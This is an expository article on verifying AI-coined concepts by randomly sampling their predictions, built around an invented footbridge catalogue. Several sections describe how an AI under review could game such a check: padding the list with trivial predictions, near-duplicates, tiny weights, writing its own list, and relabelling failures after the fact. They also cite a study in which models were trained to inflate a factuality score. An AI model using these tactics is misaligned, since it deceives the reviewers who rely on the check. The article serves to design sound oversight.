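# Checking an AI-coined concept by randomly sampling its predictions

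## What is being checked and what a random sample measures

Random spot-checking tests a general claim without requiring the reviewer to follow the reasoning behind it. The reviewer picks a random sample of the predictions the claim implies, checks whether each is true, and uses the results to estimate how common false predictions could be among the rest. Factory inspectors and ore buyers have long used this method. It now has a new use in artificial intelligence, because an AI can coin a concept that none of its reviewers can follow but that may still imply predictions people can check one at a time.

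Here, a concept is a property or category that an AI has coined, together with the AI's claim about whatever falls under it. A prediction is one checkable consequence of the concept for one particular case. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use the related term "machine concept" for a property whose value on any input depends on some function of the machine. Their examples range from a familiar one, the machine refusing to answer, to an imagined "superhuman chess strategy concept 37". They suggest testing whether a person has grasped such a concept by asking the person to predict its value on new examples. Spot-checking requires less, because the reviewer only has to tell whether the AI's predictions about the cases that fall under the concept come true, not which cases those are.

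### Why reviewers may meet concepts they cannot follow

AI safety research gives one reason to expect this. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not pursuing a hidden objective. People put these assessments together at first, and the agents do so later. Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' assessments to drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to humans. If people can't follow an argument, they can't find its mistakes by reading it.

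That is a forecast, and the same paper gives a reason not to expect too much of spot-checks. Researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to test stand-ins and judge how much the results mean. Sampling helps only to the extent that the unfamiliar concept has consequences someone can test.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) gives a small example of an opaque definition with testable consequences. It added new words to Google's language model Gemma and trained each word to stand for a kind of answer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Gemma then described the new words, and the paper tested those descriptions in prompts. Some descriptions worked even though they looked odd or irrelevant to people. For example, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" produced short answers, and the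 same request worked on another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Few readers would guess that "lack" means "be brief", but anyone can test it by measuring the length of the answers.

Strong AI work doesn't always introduce new concepts, though. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof introduced no new concepts and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts.

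### One million footbridges

In an invented example, an AI goes through a catalogue of footbridge designs and labels one million of them "braced". The reviewer, a competent engineer, cannot understand the AI's definition. The AI claims that every braced design will survive a standard load test. Each test takes an hour, so testing them all would take 114 years of continuous work, and the reviewer has time for a few hundred tests. One thousand of the braced designs, or 0.1%, are for very windy sites.

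The property the AI calls "braced" may differ from what engineers usually mean by the word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that a new word lets people refer to a machine's concept without understanding it, and that the concept may only partly overlap with human ones.

The **population** is the full list of predictions that the reviewer draws from, or the procedure that generates them. In the example, it is a list of one million predictions, each of the form "this design will survive". Statisticians call such a list a frame. W. Edwards Deming (1975) describes a frame in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* as a set of identifiable units, any of which the investigator may select.

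The **draw distribution** sets the chance of picking each prediction in the population. The simplest choice gives every design the same chance, one in a million.

The **error rate** is the probability that a prediction picked by the draw distribution is false. Write pᵢ for the chance of picking design i, and let fᵢ be 1 if that design would collapse and 0 if it would survive. Then

error rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀₀₀₀.

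With equal chances this is just the share of designs that would collapse, so 20,000 weak designs would mean an error rate of 2%.

With unequal chances, the same bridges can produce a very different error rate. Suppose all thousand windy-site designs would collapse and the other 999,000 would survive. If every design has an equal chance of being drawn, the error rate is 0.1%. If the reviewer instead flips a coin before each draw, picking a windy-site design on heads and one of the others on tails, the error rate is 50%. "The concept is 99.9% accurate" therefore has no definite meaning unless we know how the cases were picked. A tiny error rate is also not very reassuring if the rare failures do most of the harm.

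Before testing, the reviewer must choose two more numbers. The **tolerated error rate**, written ε (epsilon), is the error rate that the sample should rule out. In this example it is 1%, or 10,000 collapsing designs if each design has an equal chance of being drawn. The **risk of wrongly passing**, written δ (delta), is the largest allowed chance that a concept with an error rate of ε or more passes the whole procedure. Here it is 5%. If the reviewer never misjudges a test, 299 tests without a collapse are enough for these values, and they take about seven and a half working weeks.

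δ is an upper limit on the chance that a given bad concept passes. If a concept has an error rate of at least 1% and the whole procedure is repeated many times with fresh draws, the concept will pass in at most about 5% of the repeats. People easily confuse δ with the probability that a concept which has passed is bad, which also depends on the share of bad concepts among those submitted. Suppose 1,000 concepts arrive for review, 900 with an error rate of exactly 1% and 100 with no errors. About 45 of the bad concepts pass, along with all 100 good ones, so roughly 31% of the concepts that pass are bad, even though only about 5% of the bad concepts passed.

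### Four claims that are easy to confuse

After a clean run of tests, it is tempting to slide from one of these claims to another:

1. Every braced design will survive the load test.
2. Few braced designs will fail it.
3. Being braced explains why they survive.
4. "Braced" will be a useful category in new work, say for railway bridges or a new kind of steel.

The claim that few designs will fail is the only one a random sample measures directly, because it is about a proportion in a known list. Deming called studies of this kind enumerative. One of his examples is a buyer who assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide how much to offer. The buyer wants to know "merely how many", in Deming's words, and doesn't need to know why.

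Four fields help measure that proportion or get more out of each check. Statistics supplies formulas for bounding the error rate in a population from the number of failures in a sample. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones, applies when the AI found its concept by searching through data. Property testing uses known relations between the parts of a large object, so that a few checks can reveal when the object is far from having the required property. Research on probabilistically checkable proofs has found ways to write a proof so redundantly that a reader who checks a few random places will probably catch any attempt to prove something false.

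#### Every prediction is true

A single collapse refutes the claim that every design survives, but proving the claim would require testing all million designs. After a sample with no collapses, the probability a reviewer should give the claim depends mostly on what the reviewer believed beforehand.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, describes a calculation that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. Suppose the reviewer initially treats every possible number of sound bridge designs, from none to all one million, as equally likely. Then the chance beforehand that n randomly picked designs are all sound is 1/(n + 1), for any n up to a million. If 299 sampled designs are all sound, the chance that all million are sound is 1/1,000,001 divided by 1/300, or about 0.03%, but the chance that the next design tested is sound is 300/301, or about 99.7%.

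Before any test, a second reviewer gives even odds that all million designs are sound, and spreads the remaining half of the probability evenly as before. After the same 299 survivals, this reviewer is 99.7% sure that every design is sound. The tests can do little to settle the reviewers' disagreement about this, because even if five designs were weak, 299 draws would miss all five more than 99% of the time. The reviewers are much closer on whether fewer than 1% of the designs would collapse, since both are now at least 95% sure of it.

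A mathematical proof can show that a claim holds in every case, which sampling can't, even if nobody understands the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it the next day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages and that people can barely read it. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but haven't yet learned much from the proof about why.

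#### The concept explains why the predictions are true

Accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is correct. The classic example is Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, in which planets move in small circles whose centers move along larger ones. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) cites it as a false theory that predicted the planets' motions accurately.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, produced something similar with a neural network. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving under Newton's laws. On unseen sequences, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. A random spot-check of those predictions would have gone very well. The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational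 force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

Part of that failure came from how the model took in its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the positions, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model received. When it received only two, its internal state encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. When it received a hundred, it encoded the geometry of the orbit's ellipse better than the force, and it also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A reviewer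 who spot-checked predictions would therefore have picked the model that fitted ellipses. The simulated orbits really were ellipses, so that model described them correctly and lacked only the mechanism. A quantity can also be readable from a network's internal state without the network using it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how each model reached its answers than about how well it predicted.

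The footbridge designs that "braced" picks out might survive because they all happen to use thick steel, and the load tests would give the same results.

#### The concept will serve in new uses

The force experiment is also relevant here. Vafa and colleagues gave a new task from the same physics to a model that predicted positions extremely well, and the model did badly.

Deming had drawn the general distinction fifty years earlier. He called a study analytic if its purpose is to guide action on future products or patients, and he thought that even a complete test could not settle what those would be like. Testing every item from last week's production, for example, gives a full answer for that week but is inconclusive about the next. No statistical method, he wrote, can extrapolate to other patients, other climates or higher voltages than those in the test. Only knowledge of the subject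 can fill the gap, and reviewers don't have enough of it when they can't follow the concept.

In one of Deming's examples, a large airline wrote to assure him that nine new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service. Deming asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. He resolved from then on to make the engineer, or whoever knew the subject, specify the ranges of stress before the tests, and to explain that the results would be valid only within those ranges.

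## Writing the list of predictions to draw from

A reviewer can't randomly sample a concept's consequences until someone has decided what they are and where one ends and the next begins. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce saw this difficulty. His *MS 473-474* (1903), the manuscript of one of his Lowell lectures, sorts arguments from experience into three orders. The weakest is the "pooh-pooh argument", which infers that something never happens because nobody has evidence that it does. The next is the argument from fulfilled predictions. One of Peirce's examples was Maxwell's hypothesis that light is an electromagnetic wave, which predicted radio waves and later the pressure that light exerts. The strongest is sampling, in which the investigator names a characteristic in advance and estimates from a sample what share of a class of things has it.

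Only random sampling lets us estimate what share of a theory's predictions are true. Maxwell's theory had impressive successes, but nobody can tell from them what percentage of its predictions are true. Peirce still valued fulfilled predictions, because someone who keeps testing a theory's predictions learns early if it is starting to fail.

Spot-checking a concept means treating its predictions as a class and sampling them, which Peirce thought was usually impossible. He described random selection as a method that would, in the long run, take every object in a collection equally often. He held that this works only if the collection is "enumerable", by which he meant finite, and that when it works, it comes close to the certainty of a demonstration. But a concept's consequences have no obvious end. Elsewhere, Peirce added that predictions are not units, because one can be more detailed than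 another, so a batch of them can't be a strictly random sample of everything the hypothesis implies.

Suppose an AI claims that each of 1,000 bridge designs will survive wind, snow and a crowd, and 30 of them would fail in wind only. If the list has one prediction per design, 30 of 1,000 predictions are false, an error rate of 3%. If it has three predictions per design, one for each hazard, 30 of 3,000 are false, an error rate of 1%. Both rates are correct for the same claim about the same bridges, but a reviewer who tolerates an error rate of 2% would want to reject the concept at 3% and accept it at 1%. The footbridge example has a definite error rate only because each entry in its list must cover one design and one load test.

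### A finite list or a generator

A finite list is the easier kind of population to work with because anyone can count it, search it for repeats and confirm later that a drawn entry was on it. But some claims cover too many cases to list. If the AI says that every possible braced design will survive, the reviewer needs a generator, a program that produces a new case each time it runs.

Peirce's restriction doesn't rule out generators. No procedure can give every member of an infinite collection the same chance of selection, but the chances can be unequal. For example, if you flip a coin until it lands heads, it takes one flip half the time and two flips a quarter of the time, and every positive whole number has some chance of being the count. Any such procedure has a well-defined error rate.

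The error rate is then specific to that generator, and another reasonable generator may have a different one. Suppose braced designs collapse if they span more than 50 meters and otherwise survive, and two programs each pick random braced designs with spans between 5 and 60 meters. One picks spans evenly, and about 18% of its designs collapse. The other picks them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that spans of 5 to 10 meters come up as often as spans of 20 to 40, and about 7% of its designs collapse.

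Auditors face the same choice with company accounts. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, quotes a definition of the population as both the data that the sample comes from and the data that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. With a generator, it is easy to sample from the output and forget to check that it is also the set we want to draw conclusions about.

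### How much each prediction should weigh

Once there is a list, the reviewer has to choose the draw distribution. A simple way is to give each prediction i a weight wᵢ and draw it with probability

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N),

where N is the number of predictions. The error rate is then the share of the total weight that sits on false predictions.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 designs for windy sites would collapse, and none of the other 999,000 would. Suppose also that builders use each windy-site design 20 times as often as each of the others, and that a collapse at a windy site would do 1,000 times as much harm as one elsewhere.

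| Weights set by | Windy-site design | Any other design | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Expected use | 20 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Harm from a collapse | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |

With a tolerated error rate of 1%, only the harm weights would give the reviewer a good chance of catching the problem. Equal weights are suited to measuring how good the catalogue is. Weights by expected use are suited to estimating how often it will fail builders who rely on it, but they require a forecast of what builders will choose. Weights by harm require a judgment about how bad each failure would be, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

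The AI shouldn't set the weights, because whoever sets them can make a weak design unlikely to be drawn by giving it a tiny weight. A weight of zero removes a design from the test altogether. AUASB, the Australian board that sets auditing standards, requires every unit in the population to have a chance of selection. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify any risk of missing an error in it. The auditor then samples only from the remaining items. A reviewer could likewise check each of the ten busiest bridges, or could sample the windy-site designs separately.

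### Who writes the list

The AI that coined the concept is the obvious choice to write the predictions because it knows the concept best, but it is also the one being tested. Even without cheating, it may write predictions that have little to do with the claim.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, measured how much this matters. They built POPPER, a system of AI agents that takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and derives narrower ones to test on existing data. One was that the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes across tissues. A separate AI step rejects proposed tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. To measure how often POPPER accepted false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled columns of the data to remove any real relationship.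 They aimed for a rate of at most 10%. On two sets of gene hypotheses, the rate was about 8% with the relevance step and 30% to 34% without it. On a third set, drawn from several sciences, removing the step raised the rate only from about 10% to 13%. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by now, so the difference the relevance step made is more informative than the rates themselves.

A prediction can fail even though the claim is right, which causes a false alarm, or come true even though the claim is wrong, in which case its success is no evidence for the claim. POPPER's relevance step addresses the second problem by requiring that the effect a test looks for should be absent if the hypothesis is false. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and passed 77% of them, while the AI step passed 85%. An AI filter therefore helps, but a person should still check the tests it passes.

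POPPER is also a partial exception to Peirce's view that fulfilled predictions yield no number. Its agents choose their tests instead of drawing them at random, but it still limits the chance of endorsing a false hypothesis. It can't estimate what share of the hypothesis's predictions are true.

A reviewer can avoid much of the risk of a selective list by taking the cases from a source that predates the concept. In the footbridge example, the catalogue came first and the AI only added labels. If the AI had written the catalogue, it could have left out any design that looked doubtful. The PCAOB warns auditors that they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

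The list should still leave out the cases that suggested the concept to the AI. Peirce's 1908 drafts of *A Neglected Argument* exclude such cases from a fair sample. Suppose the AI had already seen load-test results for half of the million designs and shaped its definition to fit them. Those 500,000 designs will survive because the AI selected them for surviving. If 2% of the other half would collapse, the error rate for the whole list is only 1%.

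### Padding and near-duplicates

Suppose the AI submits 100,000 load-test predictions and 10,000 of them are false, an error rate of 10%. It then adds 900,000 true predictions of the form "this design will hold up a 300-gram weight". The list now has a million predictions, and the same 10,000 are false, so the error rate falls to 1%.

Before the padding, getting 299 draws without a failure was practically impossible. After the padding, it happens about 5% of the time, because only about 30 of the 299 draws land on a load-test prediction. With 9.9 million pigeon predictions instead, the error rate would be 0.1% and the concept would pass about 74% of the time. The statistics are correct in every case, but after the padding they describe a list that is mostly about pigeons.

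Language models can learn to exploit a score in this way. FActScore, a popular measure of factual accuracy, breaks a text into small claims and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. Mistral-7B scored 54% on ordinary biographies, 83% after training on obvious facts and 78% after training on repetition. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82% with obvious facts.

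Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to score. If one claim follows from another, it keeps at most one of them. It also prefers informative claims, giving each claim c the weight

w(c) = −log P(c | trivial facts),

where the trivial facts are ones that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that is certain given those facts has a weight of zero, and surprising claims weigh more. CORE then picks the compatible set with the largest total weight. With this selection GPT-2's biographies of obvious facts fell from 82% to below 1%, while Mistral's ordinary ones only fell from 54% to 50%. The method relies on language models to judge what follows from what and how surprising a claim is, and Jiang and colleagues don't promise that it stops every trick.

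For footbridges, a more direct test of triviality is to load-test some designs that the AI did *not* call braced. If 99 out of 100 of those survive too, "this braced design will survive" is nearly a pigeon prediction itself, and the concept may pass the spot-check without being useful.

Near-duplicates have the same effect as padding and are harder to spot. Suppose 900,000 of the braced designs are the same sound bridge in different colors, while the other 100,000 are all different and 10% of them would collapse. The error rate is again 1%. About 269 of the 299 tests would be of the same bridge, and the reviewer would learn no more from them than from one test. Merging the copies into one entry brings the error rate back to 10%.

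However, it isn't always right to count the merged copies as one prediction. If builders really are going to put up that one bridge 900,000 times, the error rate they experience will be 1%. The reviewer should then merge the copies but give the merged entry a weight of 900,000. That keeps the error rate at 1%, and the reviewer can reuse one test result every time the entry is drawn. This assumes that the color makes no difference to the load test, which an engineer can judge without understanding "braced". Using looser relations between predictions takes more care, but can also make each check more informative.

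### Is it braced, and does it survive?

The prediction "This braced design will survive" combines two questions, whether the design falls under the concept and whether it does what the AI says such designs do.

Suppose the reviewer tests 100 designs from the list and four collapse, but the AI had mislabeled three of those four as "braced" when they didn't meet its own definition. Only one failure counts against the claim that designs meeting the definition survive, while all four count against the claim that designs the AI labels braced survive. A builder who can't follow the definition must rely on the label, so for most purposes all four should count. This is a reason to define the population by the AI's recorded labels rather than by what "braced" really means.

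Membership is still worth sampling separately, since this shows whether errors come from the definition or from how the AI applies it. The sample should come from the whole catalogue, because a sample of designs labeled "braced" would miss any that the AI wrongly left out. If the AI has written its definition as a program, the reviewer can run it and compare the results with the AI's labels. Otherwise, the reviewer can show the AI 300 designs again in a new session, without their names. If 30 labels change, the labels depend on something besides the design. If none change, the AI is consistent but may be repeating the same mistakes.

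### "Not really braced"

Keeping the two questions apart also prevents the AI from explaining away failures. When a design collapses in the load test, the AI may reply that, on reflection, the design wasn't really braced. Even if the reply is sincere, no result can count against the concept if the reviewer accepts such replies. Suppose 15 of 299 tested designs collapse and the AI relabels all 15. The record would then show 284 survivals in 284 tests, and it would still show no failures if 150 designs had collapsed and been relabeled.

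Peirce wrote that fitting a hypothesis to facts already known is a proper part of inquiry, but that it proves "nothing but the ingenuity" of the fit. By that standard, the AI can revise its definition after the collapses, and the new version may well be better. But the new version is a new concept and needs a fresh sample without the 15 designs that prompted the change. Those 15 failures still count against the old concept. To enforce this, the reviewer must fix the labels before drawing the sample.

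A vague prediction also gives the AI an excuse for failure before the test is run. If the AI predicts that "this design will survive if properly built", it can blame every collapse on the builder. The prediction should specify the test and what counts as failing it.

The reviewer may also draw entries that can't be tested. In auditing, if the test doesn't apply to an item, the auditor tests a replacement under the AUASB standard. Sometimes the test applies but the auditor can't carry it out, perhaps because documents are missing. PCAOB then lets the auditor leave the item untested if the conclusion would hold even with that item wrong. Otherwise, the auditor should look for another way to test it and consider why the documents are missing. A reviewer who draws a blank catalogue page can therefore draw again. A braced design whose drawings are missing is more serious, because the footbridge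 plan allows no collapses, and counting this design as one would mean rejecting the concept.

### Quizzing people on new examples

A person who has learned to recognize braced designs could check whether a design is braced without asking the AI. The quiz on new examples that Kim and colleagues suggest, graded against the machine's own answers, would measure whether the person has learned this. With 20 new designs, half of them braced, someone guessing by coin flip will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. When nobody can obtain the machine's answer, Kim and colleagues would instead measure whether the person does better at some task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up after learning a machine's chess concept.

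*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) used quizzes of this kind for concepts that a model had found in images. Participants saw four images of one concept and chose another image that belonged with them. In another task, they picked the one image in a set that didn't belong. Answering "none" counted as wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of the method. The intruder in a set of animal pictures was the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thought the concept was "not a bird" and someone who thought it was "not black" would both have picked it correctly. An engineer could likewise pass a quiz on "braced" by looking for thick steel, but would then misjudge a braced design made of thin steel. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) split concepts into their defining components and showed that a language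 model, too, can predict new cases successfully while recovering those components poorly. People may differ from language models here, but the quiz alone can't show that they do.

A better quiz includes designs on which the likely shortcuts give different answers, such as braced designs in thin steel and unbraced ones in thick steel. The answer key also needs protection because it is made up of the AI's own labels. Kim and colleagues warn that their approach relies on a cooperative model and could miss important behavior in a deceptive one.

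A quiz tests only whether people can recognize which cases fit the concept. An engineer might learn to identify every braced design correctly and still find that a third of them collapse.

### A procedure for writing the list

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the test and says what counts as failing it.
2. Decide what one entry is, for example one design and one load test, and don't change this later.
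3. Take the cases from a source that the AI didn't write and have the AI label all of them. If no finite source will do, write a generator and keep the exact program.
4. Remove the cases whose results the AI had already seen.
5. Merge near-duplicates and strike out predictions that would come true without the concept. Then read 20 entries picked at random. Reading takes minutes where testing takes hours, and if a tenth of the list is still padding, 20 entries will include some of it about 88% of the time.
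6. Choose the weights according to what the result is for, leaving none at zero. Set aside any entries that are too important to leave to chance and check them all.
7. Write down what will happen if a drawn entry turns out to be untestable.
8. Save the list, labels and weights where neither the AI nor the reviewer can alter them.

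## How many checks bound the error rate

The number of predictions the reviewer needs to draw from the saved list depends on the tolerated error rate and the accepted risk of wrongly passing the concept. The length of the list hardly matters unless the list is short. The calculations assume that every check gives the right verdict and that the draws are independent.

### A run without failures

Suppose a concept's error rate is at least ε. A randomly drawn prediction then comes true with probability at most 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that n predictions all come true is at most

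(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The reviewer wants this to be no larger than δ. Taking natural logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

There is a simpler formula that errs slightly on the safe side. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the chance of a clean run is at most e^(−εn), so

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

checks always suffice. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact formula gives 299 checks and the simpler one gives 300. The table uses the exact formula.

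| Tolerated error rate (ε) | Checks at δ = 5% | Checks at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ruling out an error rate ε one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many checks, while cutting δ, the risk of wrongly passing, from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more. For the footbridges, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% at δ = 5% would take about 75 working weeks. The number of designs doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 tests give the same bound for a catalogue of a billion designs as for one of a million.

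### The rule of three

The same formula also gives the error rates that a finished sample rules out. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so after n checks without a failure, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, popularized this "rule of three."

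Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as "the method of choice" based on one such series. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

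If all 299 footbridges survive, the exact limit is 0.997%, or 9,969 weak designs out of a million. With that many weak designs, 299 random tests would miss all of them 5% of the time. With 5,000, the tests would miss them all 22% of the time, and with 1,000, 74% of the time. A clean run of 299 is therefore good evidence against there being 20,000 weak designs, but hardly any against there being 1,000.

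The reviewer might learn more by recording how close each bridge came to collapsing, but only by assuming something about how strength varies from design to design. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, tested one such assumption, a bell curve, on simulated measurements from a lopsided distribution in which 5% of values exceeded a danger threshold. They drew 5,000 samples of ten measurements each, fitted a bell curve to each sample and used it to estimate the share of values above the threshold. The estimate was too low in 68% of the samples. Using thirty measurements per sample didn't help, as the estimate was then too low in 71%.

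Nuclear engineers use a version of the zero-failure rule called Wilks' formula, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The chance that none of n randomly chosen objects is among the most radioactive 1% is 0.99ⁿ. So after 299 measurements, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all the objects are more radioactive than the highest one measured. Blatman and colleagues had only 21 measurements of waste objects in one case, which raised that limit from 1% to 13.3%.

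### When some checks fail

A plan that allows no failures can reject good concepts. A concept with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the reviewer tolerates, will still fail a 299-test plan about 26% of the time. The reviewer can reduce such rejections by allowing a few failures and running more tests.

The usual way to calculate the limit when there are failures is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. If k of n checks fail, the upper bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly δ:

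C(n,0)(1 − U)ⁿ + C(n,1)U(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k)Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ,

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of n. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and it gives the zero-failure rule again. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(1−δ, k+1, n−k) solves the equation.

| Collapses (k) | Upper bound after 299 tests | Tests needed to rule out 1% with k collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997% | 299 |
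| 1 | 1.58% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.09% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.57% | 773 |

All of these figures use δ = 5%. With the 773-test plan, a concept with an error rate of 0.1% passes about 99% of the time, while one with an error rate of 1% passes at most 5% of the time. The reviewer has to choose a row before testing, because starting with 299 tests and extending to 473 after one collapse would raise the risk of wrongly passing a concept to about 7.6%.

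The interval taught in many introductory courses, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when the sample contains no errors. The observed rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject this interval for this kind of work and instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound to vet control software whose vendor keeps how it works secret. They accept the software only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a threshold chosen beforehand. They restart the simulator in a new random state before each trial to keep the trials independent.

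Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because it is calculated from the exact probability of each number of failures. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the interval's actual coverage is at least the stated level and often higher. A spot-check that uses this interval therefore errs on the side of caution.

### Short lists and batches

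So far the same design could come up twice. In practice the reviewer would set tested designs aside, which helps a little. Each survivor that leaves the list raises the share of weak designs among those that remain. If M of N designs are weak and all are equally likely to be drawn, the chance that n different designs all survive is

(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

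To rule out a 1% error rate at δ = 5%, the reviewer still needs 299 tests for a list of a million designs, but 294 for 10,000 and 258 for 1,000. For a list of 100, a 1% error rate means one weak design, and the reviewer must test 95 designs to have a 95% chance of finding it. When some tests fail, *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a fast method for calculating exact intervals for the number of bad items on a finite list.

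Drawing designs in batches increases the number of tests needed by far more than setting tested designs aside reduces it. Similar designs on the list don't invalidate the calculation as long as the reviewer draws each one separately. But the reviewer may find it easier to pick a bridge manufacturer at random and test ten of its designs. If one survives, the others probably will too, so ten tests may provide little more information than one.

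Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample size by a design effect

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of units in each batch and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. In his example, an aid project wants to know what share of households still use a donated cooking stove. A survey visits whole villages of 75 households each, with ρ = 0.2, so D is 15.8. The survey needs 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to learn what about 450 independently chosen households would have shown.

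### Detecting an error rate and measuring it

Stevenson also calculates how many cattle a vet must test to measure how common a disease is. If about 15% of the animals are infected, the vet must test 545 to get within 3 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. But testing 19 would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one infected animal.

The gap widens as the numbers get smaller. In a sample of n checks, the share of failures typically misses the true error rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. To make that distance equal to g, the reviewer needs about

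n = 4p(1 − p)/g²

checks. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/g². A reviewer with no idea of the error rate who wants to measure it to within one percentage point should therefore plan for about 10,000 checks. Halving g quadruples the number. Measuring to within a tenth of a point would take a million checks, as many as there are designs in the catalogue.

A better method of analysis would not avoid this. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) states the known result that any method for estimating a coin's bias to within g needs a number of tosses at least proportional to 1/g². For example, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.5% of the time takes more than 2,500 flips if the verdict must be right 99% of the time for either coin.

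Detection is cheaper because a perfect concept never fails. One failure is enough to tell a perfect concept from one with an error rate of 1%, and the reviewer only has to wait for it, which takes about 1/ε checks on average. Two coins with nearly equal biases both land heads and tails all the time, so the reviewer has to wait until a slight surplus of heads stands out from chance. A lemma in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) covers both situations. Deciding which of two coins has bias a and which has bias b takes a number of tosses proportional to at least

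min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b) / (b − a)².

Telling an error rate of ½ from one of ½ + g takes about 1/(2g²) checks, while telling ε/2 from ε takes about 2/ε. An error rate near zero is therefore easier to estimate than one near a half, but a precise estimate still takes many checks. At 95% confidence, measuring a rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 40,000 checks, whereas 299 checks with no errors are enough to rule out a rate that high.

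### Why nothing beats 1/ε if the cases are unrelated

If the result for one design gives no information about any other, a reviewer can't reduce the number of tests below 299 by choosing designs in a pattern or by using each result to choose the next design.

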